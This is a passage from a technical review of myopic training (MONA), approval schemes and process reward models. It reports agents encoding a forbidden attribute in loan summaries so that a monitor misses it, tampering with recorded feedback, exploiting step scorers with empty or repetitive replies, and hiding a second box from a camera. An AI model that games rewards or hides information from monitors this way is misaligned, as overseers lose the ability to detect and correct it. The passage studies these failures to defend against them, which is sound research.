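Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. In one gridworld, the agent should push a box upward, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives the agent 5 points each time it steps there. Standard agents exploited such faults. Agents with the filter ended up performing about as well as agents trained on the true reward, which the filter had no access to. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

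The protection depended on what the estimate had learned earlier. Without initial training on safe data, filtered agents in the box task behaved like standard ones, while 300 steps of that training protected the agents in every seed. A variant that compared the agent before and after a single update was unreliable, because the agent's behavior changed only after the critic had started to assign the hack a high value, and by then the estimate was also higher for the hack. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model worked as well as training on the true reward, but it failed in tasks where the frozen model contained errors.

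The method does not shorten the agent's horizon, and it cannot reject a hack that already has a high estimated value. The trivial tests would probably be such a case. A reward model that had learned to predict the share of tests passed would predict a full score for code that passes ten trivial tests. The reward would match the prediction, so the method would accept the experience without a check.

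## Scoring a step by letting a frozen model finish the task

A trainer can estimate the value of a step without a critic by having another model finish the task from there and using the reward that model earns as the approval for the step. If the other model is frozen, meaning training never changes it, the agent cannot coordinate with its own later self. Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of approval on a two-step task about loan applications, and the reward hack that MONA had prevented came back.

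### The loan task

The agent reviews an application for a $5,000 loan in two steps. It first summarizes the facts that matter for the decision, then accepts or rejects the application based only on that summary. The application states the applicant's nationality, which the agent is supposed to omit from the summary and ignore in the decision.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that using nationality would be an advantage. They drew each applicant's age, income, gender, education and occupation at random and set expenses close to income. They labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30 percent of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore matches the label in 70 percent of cases, and nationality matches it in all of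 them.

A decision earns 1 if it agrees with the label and −1 if it does not. The best an agent can do without nationality is to follow cash flow, which earns

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

An agent that uses nationality can earn a reward of 1. The researchers prefer the fairer agent, so a reward above 0.4 in this task is a sign of hacking.

A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, acting as a monitor, rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the summary mentions or alludes to nationality. The agent's reward for the summary is minus a tenth of that rating. This penalty is the only approval for the first step, and it does not reflect which facts make a summary useful.

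### Ordinary training and MONA

The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and five random seeds for each method. The MONA agents reached roughly 0.4, and the ordinary agents went well above that. Both almost never triggered the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 out of a possible 1.

The researchers tested whether nationality caused the ordinary agents' decisions by changing only the nationality in each application and keeping the original label. An agent whose decisions follow nationality in a fraction q of cases and cash flow in the rest earns 0.4 + 0.6q on the original applications and 0.4 − 1.4q on the altered ones, a difference of 2q. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

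The second step receives only the summary, so the summary's wording must have carried the information past the monitor. In ordinary training, but not in MONA, the reward for the decision also trains the summary, which encourages summaries that reveal the label.

The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and passed the information through its wording. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

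In a related experiment, *Do models say what they learn?* trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters on loan decisions with simple biases, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model came to decide entirely by the favored attribute but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. When the experimenters changed the nationality and kept the written reasoning fixed, about 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same, which suggests that nationality affected the decision mostly through the written reasoning. A commenter objected that the reasoning might be an excuse for a decision the model had already made. That model could still see the application when it decided, whereas the second step in the task by Farquhar and colleagues has only the summary to work from.

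### A frozen model makes the decision

In the key variant, a frozen model reads the summary and makes its own decision. The reward for that decision becomes the approval for the summary:

$$r^A(a_1)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid a_1)}\big[r(d,y)\big]$$

Here a₁ is the summary, π₀ the frozen model, d its decision and y the biased label. Training is still myopic, because the agent's own later decision never affects the summary's score. Farquhar and colleagues compared this approval with ratings from a language model that saw no decision. When approval was based on the frozen model's results, the agents quickly learned to exploit that approval, and changing only the nationality again changed their loan decisions.

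Two steps that train together can develop a private code. The summary step settles on certain wordings, the decision step learns to interpret them, and each improves as the other becomes more consistent. A frozen model prevents this kind of coordination because it cannot learn a code. But the agent can still adapt on its own, discovering by trial and error how the frozen model already responds to wording.

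Even a slight response to the summary's wording gives the agent an incentive to slant it. If the frozen model follows cash flow, a neutral summary earns 0.4. The agent can work out the label from the nationality and word the summary to suit it, which earns 0.4 + 0.6q if the frozen model follows the wording in a fraction q of cases. The coding example had a threshold, but here the monitor doesn't detect the difference, so the hack earns more whenever q is above zero.

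This approval equals the value of the next state under the frozen model's policy. The earlier result about expert policies therefore applies, so the agent should do at least as well as the frozen model by the reward as written, which includes the biased labels. Averaging over many sampled completions, as some methods do to produce training labels for step scores, reduces the noise in the estimate but does not remove the bias. In the causal diagram, the frozen model's decision lies on a path from the summary to the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control that decision. The agent has no incentive to control its own later decision, but it is trained on the same labels there and can learn to use the same wording.

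Some developers use this arrangement on purpose. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) describes one model that summarizes past interactions and a second that predicts further responses from the summary. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for the second's accuracy, to get as much predictive information into the summary as possible. The loan variant creates the same incentive, but the most predictive fact in that case is one the agent must not use.

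Outcome-based scores of this kind can also favor the desired behavior. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) scores a tutor model by how well a student model does on a later test. Tutors that gave away the answer in 83 to 93 percent of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, but competent tutors produced gains of 0.19 to 0.29. The paper's own 27-billion-parameter tutor gave away answers in 9 percent of conversations both before and after training. In the loan task, by contrast, the forbidden strategy earns more than the best permitted one.

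### Does the hack need two trained steps?

If a frozen model can complete the hack, the ordinary agents may not have needed to coordinate their two steps either. Farquhar and colleagues checked this by giving the agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and comparing its reward with the agents' own. They call the relative difference the learned decision advantage:

$$A=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

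A value near zero means the frozen model decides about as well from the summaries as the agent does. For ordinary training, the advantage started low and gradually rose to roughly 50 percent, about the same as for MONA. The researchers conclude that the agents first learned a hack that relied on how the base model already makes decisions, and later found a better one in which the decision step had learned to read the summaries in a way the frozen model could not.

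A high advantage is evidence of a coordinated hack only when the nationality test also shows that the agent is cheating. The MONA agents had a high advantage too, but they wrote neutral summaries and then learned to make good decisions from them. If a MONA agent earned a reward of 0.4, an advantage of 50 percent would mean the frozen model earned 0.2, which it would get by agreeing with 60 percent of the labels.

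A high advantage also doesn't mean that the code was entirely private. If an ordinary agent earned close to 1 at the end of training, the same 50 percent would leave the frozen model with about 0.5. That is still above the 0.4 available without nationality, so a model that had never learned the code could still use some of the information.

The later hack is multi-step. Farquhar and colleagues describe the early one as closer to a single-step hack, because the decision step needs no special training. MONA with the original approval prevents both, because the reward for the decision never reaches the summary. In the frozen-model variant, a well-chosen summary earns high approval by itself, so it is a single-step hack of the approval, which MONA doesn't prevent.

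Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a smaller open model, to vary its summaries with nationality without naming it. Because they trained this behavior deliberately, the study doesn't show whether the decision reward alone would have produced it. The trained model and the untrained base model both made the correct decision from the summaries about 88 percent of the time. Only the early kind of hack appeared, which the researchers attribute to differences in model capability and training stability.

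An accuracy of 88 percent corresponds to a reward of 0.76. A trainer who used the base model to finish the task would therefore score these summaries far above the 0.4 that honest summaries can earn. Yet when Anwar and colleagues asked the two models to infer the applicant's nationality, the summaries did not measurably help either model. An approver who tested a summary by trying to guess the nationality could find nothing wrong with it, even though it revealed the decision.

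There seems to be no exact replication. Google DeepMind did not release the details of its training procedure for the language-model tasks, and Heath reran only the gridworld.

### Decoupled approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen-model approval as conceptually related to decoupled approval. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced decoupled approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* to address tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that records its feedback. If the agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, an action that inflates the recorded feedback also gets the inflated score.

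Decoupled approval breaks this connection. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the query. Training changes only the probability of the query.

Let δ(s, k) be the true approval for query k in state s. Suppose tampering adds an amount c that depends on the state s′ to which the executed action leads, but not on the query. The expected policy gradient update is then

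$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws the two actions independently. The second factor is zero for the same reason a baseline cancels out of a policy gradient, so on average the agent learns as if nobody had tampered with the feedback.

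For example, suppose useful work deserves an approval of 1, and pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever score is recorded next. An agent rated on its executed action gets 1 for working and 5 for pressing the button. With decoupling, if the agent presses the button half the time, every query receives an extra 2.5 on average. Working then averages 3.5 and pressing the button 2.5, so working still scores one point higher.

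Uesato and colleagues also proved that a version for Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action, converges to the actions the supervisor prefers when a table can hold every state. Both results require tampering to add the same amount to every possible query. The researchers think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, where an action might raise its own ratings in particular. The researchers also assume that the supervisor's approval accurately reflects long-term consequences. Decoupling can make accurate approval harder, because the supervisor has to judge actions that nobody carries out.

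They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D platform that *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes. The platform stores feedback in the positions of blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In one task, the agent collected apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The results are averages over two seeds.

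| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

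Myopic training on approval accounted for most of the improvement. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples but did not seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The approval came from a value network trained on the true rewards, so it contained a lot of information about outcomes from a source the agent could not corrupt.

The frozen-model approval lacks the property that makes decoupling work. A supervisor rates a query without anyone carrying it out, whereas the frozen model acts on the very summary it is helping to score. If b(k) is the extra reward that the wording of summary k produces through the frozen model's decision, the update gains the term

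$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

This term does not vanish, because b depends on k. The summary raises its own rating, which is the case the proof excludes. Drawing two summaries and using the frozen model to score the one the agent does not pass on would not fix the problem.

### If a person finishes the task

A person could finish the task instead of the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues consider this somewhat safer than using an AI, because people will not knowingly complete a reward hack. But people may complete one without noticing, which the researchers illustrate with the loan result. They expect a similar problem if a prediction market supplies the approval.

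In the coding example, the reward can favor writing trivial tests, the first step of the hack, even if an honest programmer finishes the task. Suppose the programmer writes a genuine solution after each set of tests, and the trainer adds the share of tests passed to the approval. The solution passes all the trivial tests and a share h of the thorough ones. Trivial tests then score 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and thorough tests score 0.9 + h, so thorough tests score higher only if h is above 0.9. If the solution passes 85 percent of the thorough tests, the agent would still learn to write trivial ones.

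The risk in the loan task is that the person would respond to the wording as the model did. Farquhar said in a talk, *Optimization around Control*, that people have trouble seeing the differences between summaries unless they compare them side by side. Someone finishing the task would normally see only one summary. Showing that person the original application would help, but a decision based on the application would be a poor measure of the summary's quality.

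Research does not clearly show how people respond to wording. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared people and language models given differently worded versions of the same statements. The wording affected people's initial beliefs on two topics, but made no significant difference to how their beliefs changed on any topic. It did affect how three language models' beliefs changed, on one or two topics each. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites earlier research in which altered headlines influenced group decisions and experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision. These findings do not involve a writer trained to influence a particular reader's decisions, which is the situation this form of approval creates.

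People are also slow and expensive, so an agent would get fewer chances to learn what sways them. That offers some practical protection, but it also gives developers a reason to train a model to imitate the people's decisions, and the agent would then be training against a frozen model again.

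## Step scores computed from final answers

Finishing the task after every step is slow, whether a person or a frozen model does it. Developers can do most of this work once, in advance, by finishing a large set of attempts, labeling each step by how the attempts ended, and training a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, to predict the labels. Some process reward models learn instead from people who check solutions line by line. Automatic labels cost far less and require only a final answer that a program can check, but they make every step's score depend on outcomes.

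### Labels from sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step in a math solution as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they gave the solution up to that step to another language model, the completer, which finished it N times. With a_1 to a_N for the resulting answers and a* for the correct one, they defined a hard label and a soft label:

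$$y_{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

They used eight completions per step to label the steps of about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. They trained their scorer on the hard (yes-or-no) labels, mainly because these fit easily into ordinary language-model training.

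The soft label estimates an action value, the expected return from taking an action and then letting a given policy continue. Let μ be the completer's policy, and let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. Each completion is an independent draw from μ, so

$$\mathbb{E}[y_{\text{soft}}]=P_\mu(\text{correct answer}\mid s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)$$

With eight completions, the label's standard deviation is at most about 0.18.

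The hard label instead estimates the chance that at least one of N completions succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − q)^N if each succeeds with probability q. This is the action value of a policy that gets N tries and an answer key to pick the best one. With eight tries, a step from which the completer succeeds half the time has a 99.6 percent chance of getting a hard label of 1.

A scorer trained on such labels can rate a new step before anything follows it. But the scorer has learned from the consequences of thousands of similar steps, so its ratings still conflict with MONA's rule that approval must not depend on observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd as one of the methods their rule excludes.

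### Eight completions in the coding example

In the coding example, suppose a completion counts as correct if its code passes all the tests the agent wrote. The completer finishes the task eight times after each set of tests. Four of the eight programs pass the thorough tests and all eight pass the trivial ones, so the soft labels are 0.5 for the thorough tests and 1 for the trivial ones. The table compares several ways of scoring the tests, using the approver's earlier ratings of 0.9 and 0.8.

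| Score for the tests | Thorough | Trivial | Tests the agent learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | Thorough |
| Soft label alone | 0.5 | 1.0 | Trivial |
| Approval plus soft label | 1.4 | 1.8 | Trivial |
| Hard label alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | Either |
| Approval plus hard label | 1.9 | 1.8 | Thorough |

In every row, training optimizes only one step. The soft label is still higher for trivial tests because it already includes the later reward for the code. Sampling noise would rarely change this. When the trainer adds the label to the approval, thorough tests get the higher total only if all eight programs pass them, which has a 1 in 256 chance if each program passes with probability one half.

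The hard label does better here because it gives both trivial and thorough tests a full score and leaves the decision to the approver. But thorough tests score higher on average only if at least about a quarter of the programs pass them. If only one in ten passes, their hard label averages 0.57, and trivial tests score higher, 1.8 to 1.47.

### Other ways to turn results into step scores

Farquhar and colleagues also cite two related methods that their rule excludes. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) uses tree search, which explores many continuations of a partial solution, and trains a value model on the final answers over several rounds. GLoRe (Havrilla and colleagues, 2024) trains a scorer to judge whether the best possible policy could still solve the problem.

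For agents that act in an external environment, *AgentPRM* (2025) replaces sampled completions with temporal-difference estimates, the method used to train critics. This made it over eight times as compute-efficient as its baselines in tests with a small model, but its step scores still come from outcomes.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

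$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)-Q^\mu(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Setlur and colleagues call μ the prover. It can be a different model from the one they train, and it works best when it is moderately skilled. A very strong prover can succeed from almost any step and a very weak one fails from nearly all of them, so both hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded agents with a strong prover's plain action values, the agents learned only to rephrase the question.

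Progress scores still depend on the outcome. If the chance of success before the agent writes its tests is 0.75, thorough tests score −0.25 and trivial tests score 0.25. The gap is 0.5, the same as with the soft labels.

Implicit process rewards go further and require no step labels at all. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with a fixed reference model π_ref and trains a second model π_θ only on whether whole responses are correct. The score for a response y is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it. Since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the score splits into one term per step:

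$$R(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Each term can serve as a step score. No one finishes the task to compute it, but it describes completions all the same. Write y_{≤t} for the response up to step t, and average e^{R(y)} over all the ways the reference model could finish it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

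The logarithm of the right side is the running total of the step scores through step t, so this total summarizes how well the reference model's completions would score. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement, as one would expect if both sources contain much the same information.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several more ways to do without step labels, including one that assigns provisional labels to steps based on whether the final answer was correct.

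### What a single fit can teach

A scorer that developers fit once and then freeze can only reflect what the completer would do. Theorem C.4 of the MONA paper makes this exact. Suppose approval equals the expected value of the next state under the completer's policy μ. The one-step learner then becomes a policy π′ that picks the action with the highest Q^μ in every state. Its action is at least as good as the completer's usual choice, so

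$$V^\mu(s)\le Q^\mu(s,\pi'(s))=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,\pi'(s))+V^\mu(s')\big]$$

The same inequality applies to the next state s′, and then to the one after that. Substituting it repeatedly replaces the completer's choices with the agent's, one step at a time, until

$$V^\mu(s)\le V^{\pi'}(s)$$

The agent does at least as well as the completer from every state, which in reinforcement learning is one round of policy improvement. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with imitation, which amounts to zero rounds.

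A single round limits which hacks the agent has an incentive to set up. Trivial tests offer no protection, because any completer will pass them without trying. But some hacks need a skill that the completer lacks. Suppose the agent could add a helper function to its test file that returns the expected answers, so that code calling the helper passes every test. The completer calls the helper in only 2 percent of its completions. In the others, the unfamiliar function distracts it, and 40 percent of its programs pass instead of the usual 50. Tests with the helper then get a soft label of

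$$0.02\times 1+0.98\times 0.4\approx 0.41$$

compared with 0.5 for thorough tests without it. If the trainer uses these labels as the step scores, the agent learns to leave the helper out.

### What repeated refitting adds

The agent may still occasionally add the helper during exploration. When it does, it gets a higher reward for calling the helper in the next step, since code that calls it earns 1 and other code averages 0.4. Calling the helper is a single-step hack, so the agent learns it. If the developers then refit the scorer to the trained agent's own completions, tests with the helper score about 1, and tests without it score lower unless the agent's code is always correct. In the next round, the agent learns to add the helper on purpose.

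Alternating between fitting a value function and improving the policy is called policy iteration. In a task of T steps, exact scores and full training in every state lead to an optimal policy after at most T rounds. With one step left, an action's score is just its reward, so the first round already makes the last action optimal. Now suppose that after k rounds the agent acts optimally whenever at most k steps remain. With k + 1 steps remaining, the refitted score is

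$$Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_k}(s')\big]=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]=Q^*(s,a)$$

because only k steps remain from s′. The next round therefore makes this action optimal too. Each refit extends by at least one step the stretch over which the agent's actions fit together, even though every update trains a single step. As with the approvals equal to v*, "optimal" refers to the reward as written, including any hacks it allows.

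If developers refit the scorer after every small update, no difference from ordinary reinforcement learning remains. The policy gradient for the full return is

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

and this is what a one-step learner follows if an exact, current action value scores each step. Setlur and colleagues make a similar point about progress scores. If the prover is the agent itself, adding its progress scores to the outcome reward pushes the agent in the same direction as the outcome reward alone.

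*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which updates an implicit process reward model on every batch of the agent's responses, using only whether their final answers were correct. PRIME also adds the outcome reward directly.

Commenters discussing MONA online in 2025 reached the same conclusion. One proposed that a weaker but more trusted model judge a stronger model's suggestions, and that developers train the weaker model a little on outcome reward so that it learns which suggestions work. Another replied that the stronger model would end up suggesting exactly the actions that maximize reward, and the weaker model would carry them out. With only a little training, the pair's behavior would fall somewhere between that result and what they would do with no outcome training, with no guarantee of where. The first commenter countered that the reward would still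 reach the stronger model only through the weaker model's judgment, so some of the weaker model's good properties might survive. Policy iteration describes where such training eventually leads, but not how much protection a lightly trained evaluator would still provide.

### Adding up progress scores from a frozen model

Freezing the scorer protects only a learner that trains each step on its own score. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. This seems to contradict Theorem C.4, which promises only one round of improvement. The difference is that Jia and colleagues study agents that maximize the total over the whole trajectory. When each step leads to a definite next state, as in writing text, the total is

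$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[r_h+V^\mu(s_{h+1})-V^\mu(s_h)\big]=\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h-V^\mu(s_1)$$

because the values in between cancel, as before, and nothing follows the last step. Only the starting value depends on the completer, so maximizing the sum is the same as maximizing the outcome reward, however weak the completer.

In the example with the helper function, the tests get a progress score of 0.41 minus the starting value. Code that calls the helper raises the chance of success from 0.41 to 1, so it gets 0.59. The two scores add up to 1 minus the starting value, while thorough tests followed by the completer's code average 0.5 minus the starting value. An agent trained on the sum therefore learns to add the helper, even though nobody has refitted the scorer.

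Jia and colleagues also show that using plain action values as rewards can lead to worse policies. An agent that adds them up counts the same future success at every step, much as in the three-state example by Marklund and colleagues.

### An agent trained by refitting

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) deliberately used policy iteration on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each game allowed up to 30 actions. The agent and the scorer were both versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

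Each round began with 10,000 games by the current agent. The average return after each action became the label for that action, and the scorer learned to predict the labels. A new agent π_i then trained on the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_i(s,a)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{i-1}\big)$$

where D is the set of recorded states, Q_i the scorer, and the last term a penalty for moving away from the previous agent. No score from a later turn appears in this formula. The training is as short-sighted as MONA's, and the information about the future comes entirely from the scorer.

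The starting agent succeeded in 64.9 percent of unfamiliar games. The first fit raised this to 73.9 percent, the second to 85.8 and the third to 88.1, so refitting added 14.2 percentage points to the initial gain of 9. But some of the later gain probably came from better exploration. With the same starting agent and the same first scorer, a single round reached 82 percent when half the training states came from an expert's games, and 84 percent when the prompt encouraged the agent to try strategies.

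The designer wanted success in ALFWorld, so the experiment couldn't reveal a harmful hack of the outcome reward. It shows that one-step training and a refitted scorer can together recover much of what ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to achieve.

The agent learned to exploit errors in the scorer. In one run, success fell from 82 to 70 percent after about 400 training steps while the scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this with several scorers trained on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose. Refitting helped by replacing a scorer that the agent had learned to exploit. In safety terms, refitting both corrects errors in the scorer and weakens the limit on the agent's horizon.

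Choudhury also trained a scorer without outcome rewards by teaching it to tell an expert's moves from the agent's. With 10,000 demonstrations, the agent reached 82.8 percent after one round and 86.6 percent after two, close to the expert's 91.0 percent. So good step scores don't always require outcome labels, but this method requires an expert that can already do the task.

### Sums, minimums and last scores

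Math solutions offer more evidence of how agents exploit process reward models. For math, trainers usually combine the scores of all steps instead of training each step on its own, and how they combine the scores makes a large difference.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared two ways of combining step scores for training. The usual method trains each step on the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their alternative trains every step up to the worst one on the lowest score in the solution, and gives later steps nothing. Their scorer had learned from human step labels, so the experiment separates the effect of how scores are combined from the effect of outcome labels. They trained three models on about 8,000 math problems. The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

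| Training reward | Average accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | – |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% | Stable past step 200, hacked at about step 270 |
| Correct final answer | 48.3% | Stable |
| Lowest step score, plus answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% | Stable |

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to plan at length without ever solving the problem. Suppose three planning steps score 0.5 each and an incorrect solution step scores −0.3. The sum is 1.2 with the solution step, 1.5 without it, and 2 if a fourth planning step replaces it. If the reward is the minimum step score instead, a fourth planning step adds nothing, but leaving out the solution still raises the reward from −0.3 to 0.5.

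Near step 270, the model learned to hack the reward by giving an empty or irrelevant reply such as "Thank you.", which contained no step that the scorer would mark down. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of hack in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. The 49.3 percent comes from the best saved version of the model, before the hack.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this hack, but training with the sum still failed. The resulting accuracy was 53.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for final answers alone, but one benchmark accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points gained. On the other two models, the leads were 3.8 and 2.7 points. Training with step scores also took about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

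Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems using scores from two process reward models and no correct answers. The Skywork scorer estimates the probability of success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. The Qwen scorer is meant to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1 and accuracy fell to zero, with the model having learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step.

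To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. Wording accounted for 43 percent of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395). The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it did not produce correct answers either.

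Before this training, appending 100 specially chosen tokens to flawed solutions raised the Skywork scorer's average on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. A similar attack on the Qwen scorer failed, slightly lowering its average. Yet the Qwen scorer led to the quicker collapse during training. A scorer that withstands one kind of attack on finished solutions can still fail when an agent is free to choose what to write.

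These comparisons have limits. The trained model was small and could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so it had few chances to learn that correct reasoning is rewarded. The two scorers also differed in size and purpose as well as in how the researchers combined their scores.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two scorers that differ only in whether they were trained with labels. The agent trained against the scorer that used labels learned to hack the reward by giving empty or nonsensical responses. With the scorer trained without labels, hacking appeared substantially later, and the agent wrote a single reasoning step and stopped.

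Cheng and colleagues had also seen solutions shrink to one very long step, in their case because a formula in the training algorithm penalized solutions with more steps. Under any method that scores steps separately, an agent that decides where its steps end can merge several into one, and the scorer then can't check the work in between. MONA's two-step tasks avoid this because the environment sets the step boundaries.

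In all these experiments, the agents exploited mistakes in the scorer, so the reward rose but the number of correct answers did not. With an outcome leak, the agent would instead do well on the final result as written, but in a way the developers would dislike. The recent experiments on math problems and ALFWorld provide little evidence about such leaks, because the final result in them was also the developers' goal.

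### Where the final answer can be checked

The developers of these methods aim to bring the outcome back into the step scores. Setlur and colleagues argue that step scores should help the agent reach correct final answers, and reject the common view that they should mainly measure whether each step is correct or relevant. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach a solution, so a reviewer who penalized all of them would make some solutions harder to find.

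Early results favored step scores. Wang and colleagues used them to train Mistral-7B, raising its accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, compared with 81.8 percent when they trained it with a model that scored only complete solutions. Setlur and colleagues later reported that adding progress scores to outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 percent and made learning about six times as fast from the same amount of data.

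Jia and colleagues add a theoretical argument against paying for human step labels. Developers can fit step rewards that add up to the known total for each recorded attempt. The error in a policy's estimated return then shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, and grows with the number of steps H only as H^{3/2}. This holds only if the recorded attempts cover the actions the new policy will take. The result is about how much data learning requires, and it assumes that the total reward is correct.

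That assumption is reasonable for a math problem with a known answer, because nothing the agent writes can change the answer key. It fails in the coding example, where the agent writes the tests that later grade its code. A fixed answer key isn't always enough either, since the labels in the loan task existed before the agent wrote anything but still rewarded the use of nationality.

Even in mathematics, developers may want more than a correct answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checking only answers gives full credit to solutions that reach the right result by wrong reasoning. Cheng and colleagues had a more damaging problem when they doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that also used checked answers. At training step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and accuracy collapsed within five steps. Giving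 such solutions no reward did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

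## Approval models trained on trajectories in a gridworld

Camera Dropbox, a gridworld that Farquhar and colleagues built, has a measured reward that conflicts with the designers' goal, unlike the math and ALFWorld experiments. The gridworld is small enough to compute a value function exactly, so we can see when a value estimate is a safe source of approval.

### The camera and the boxes

Farquhar and colleagues adapted the environment from a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points toward the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. But a box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so the agent can push the other box in undetected and then push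 in the blocking box. Episodes start from random positions with both boxes away from the edges and last at most 50 steps.

The observed reward is 1 for every box that enters the hole. The intended reward, which the agent never receives, is 1 for the first box and −1 for any later one. Both rewards also subtract 0.01 for each step.

| Example episode | Observed return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
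| One box, after 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both boxes, after 20 steps | 1.80 | −0.20 |
| No box in 50 steps | −0.50 | −0.50 |

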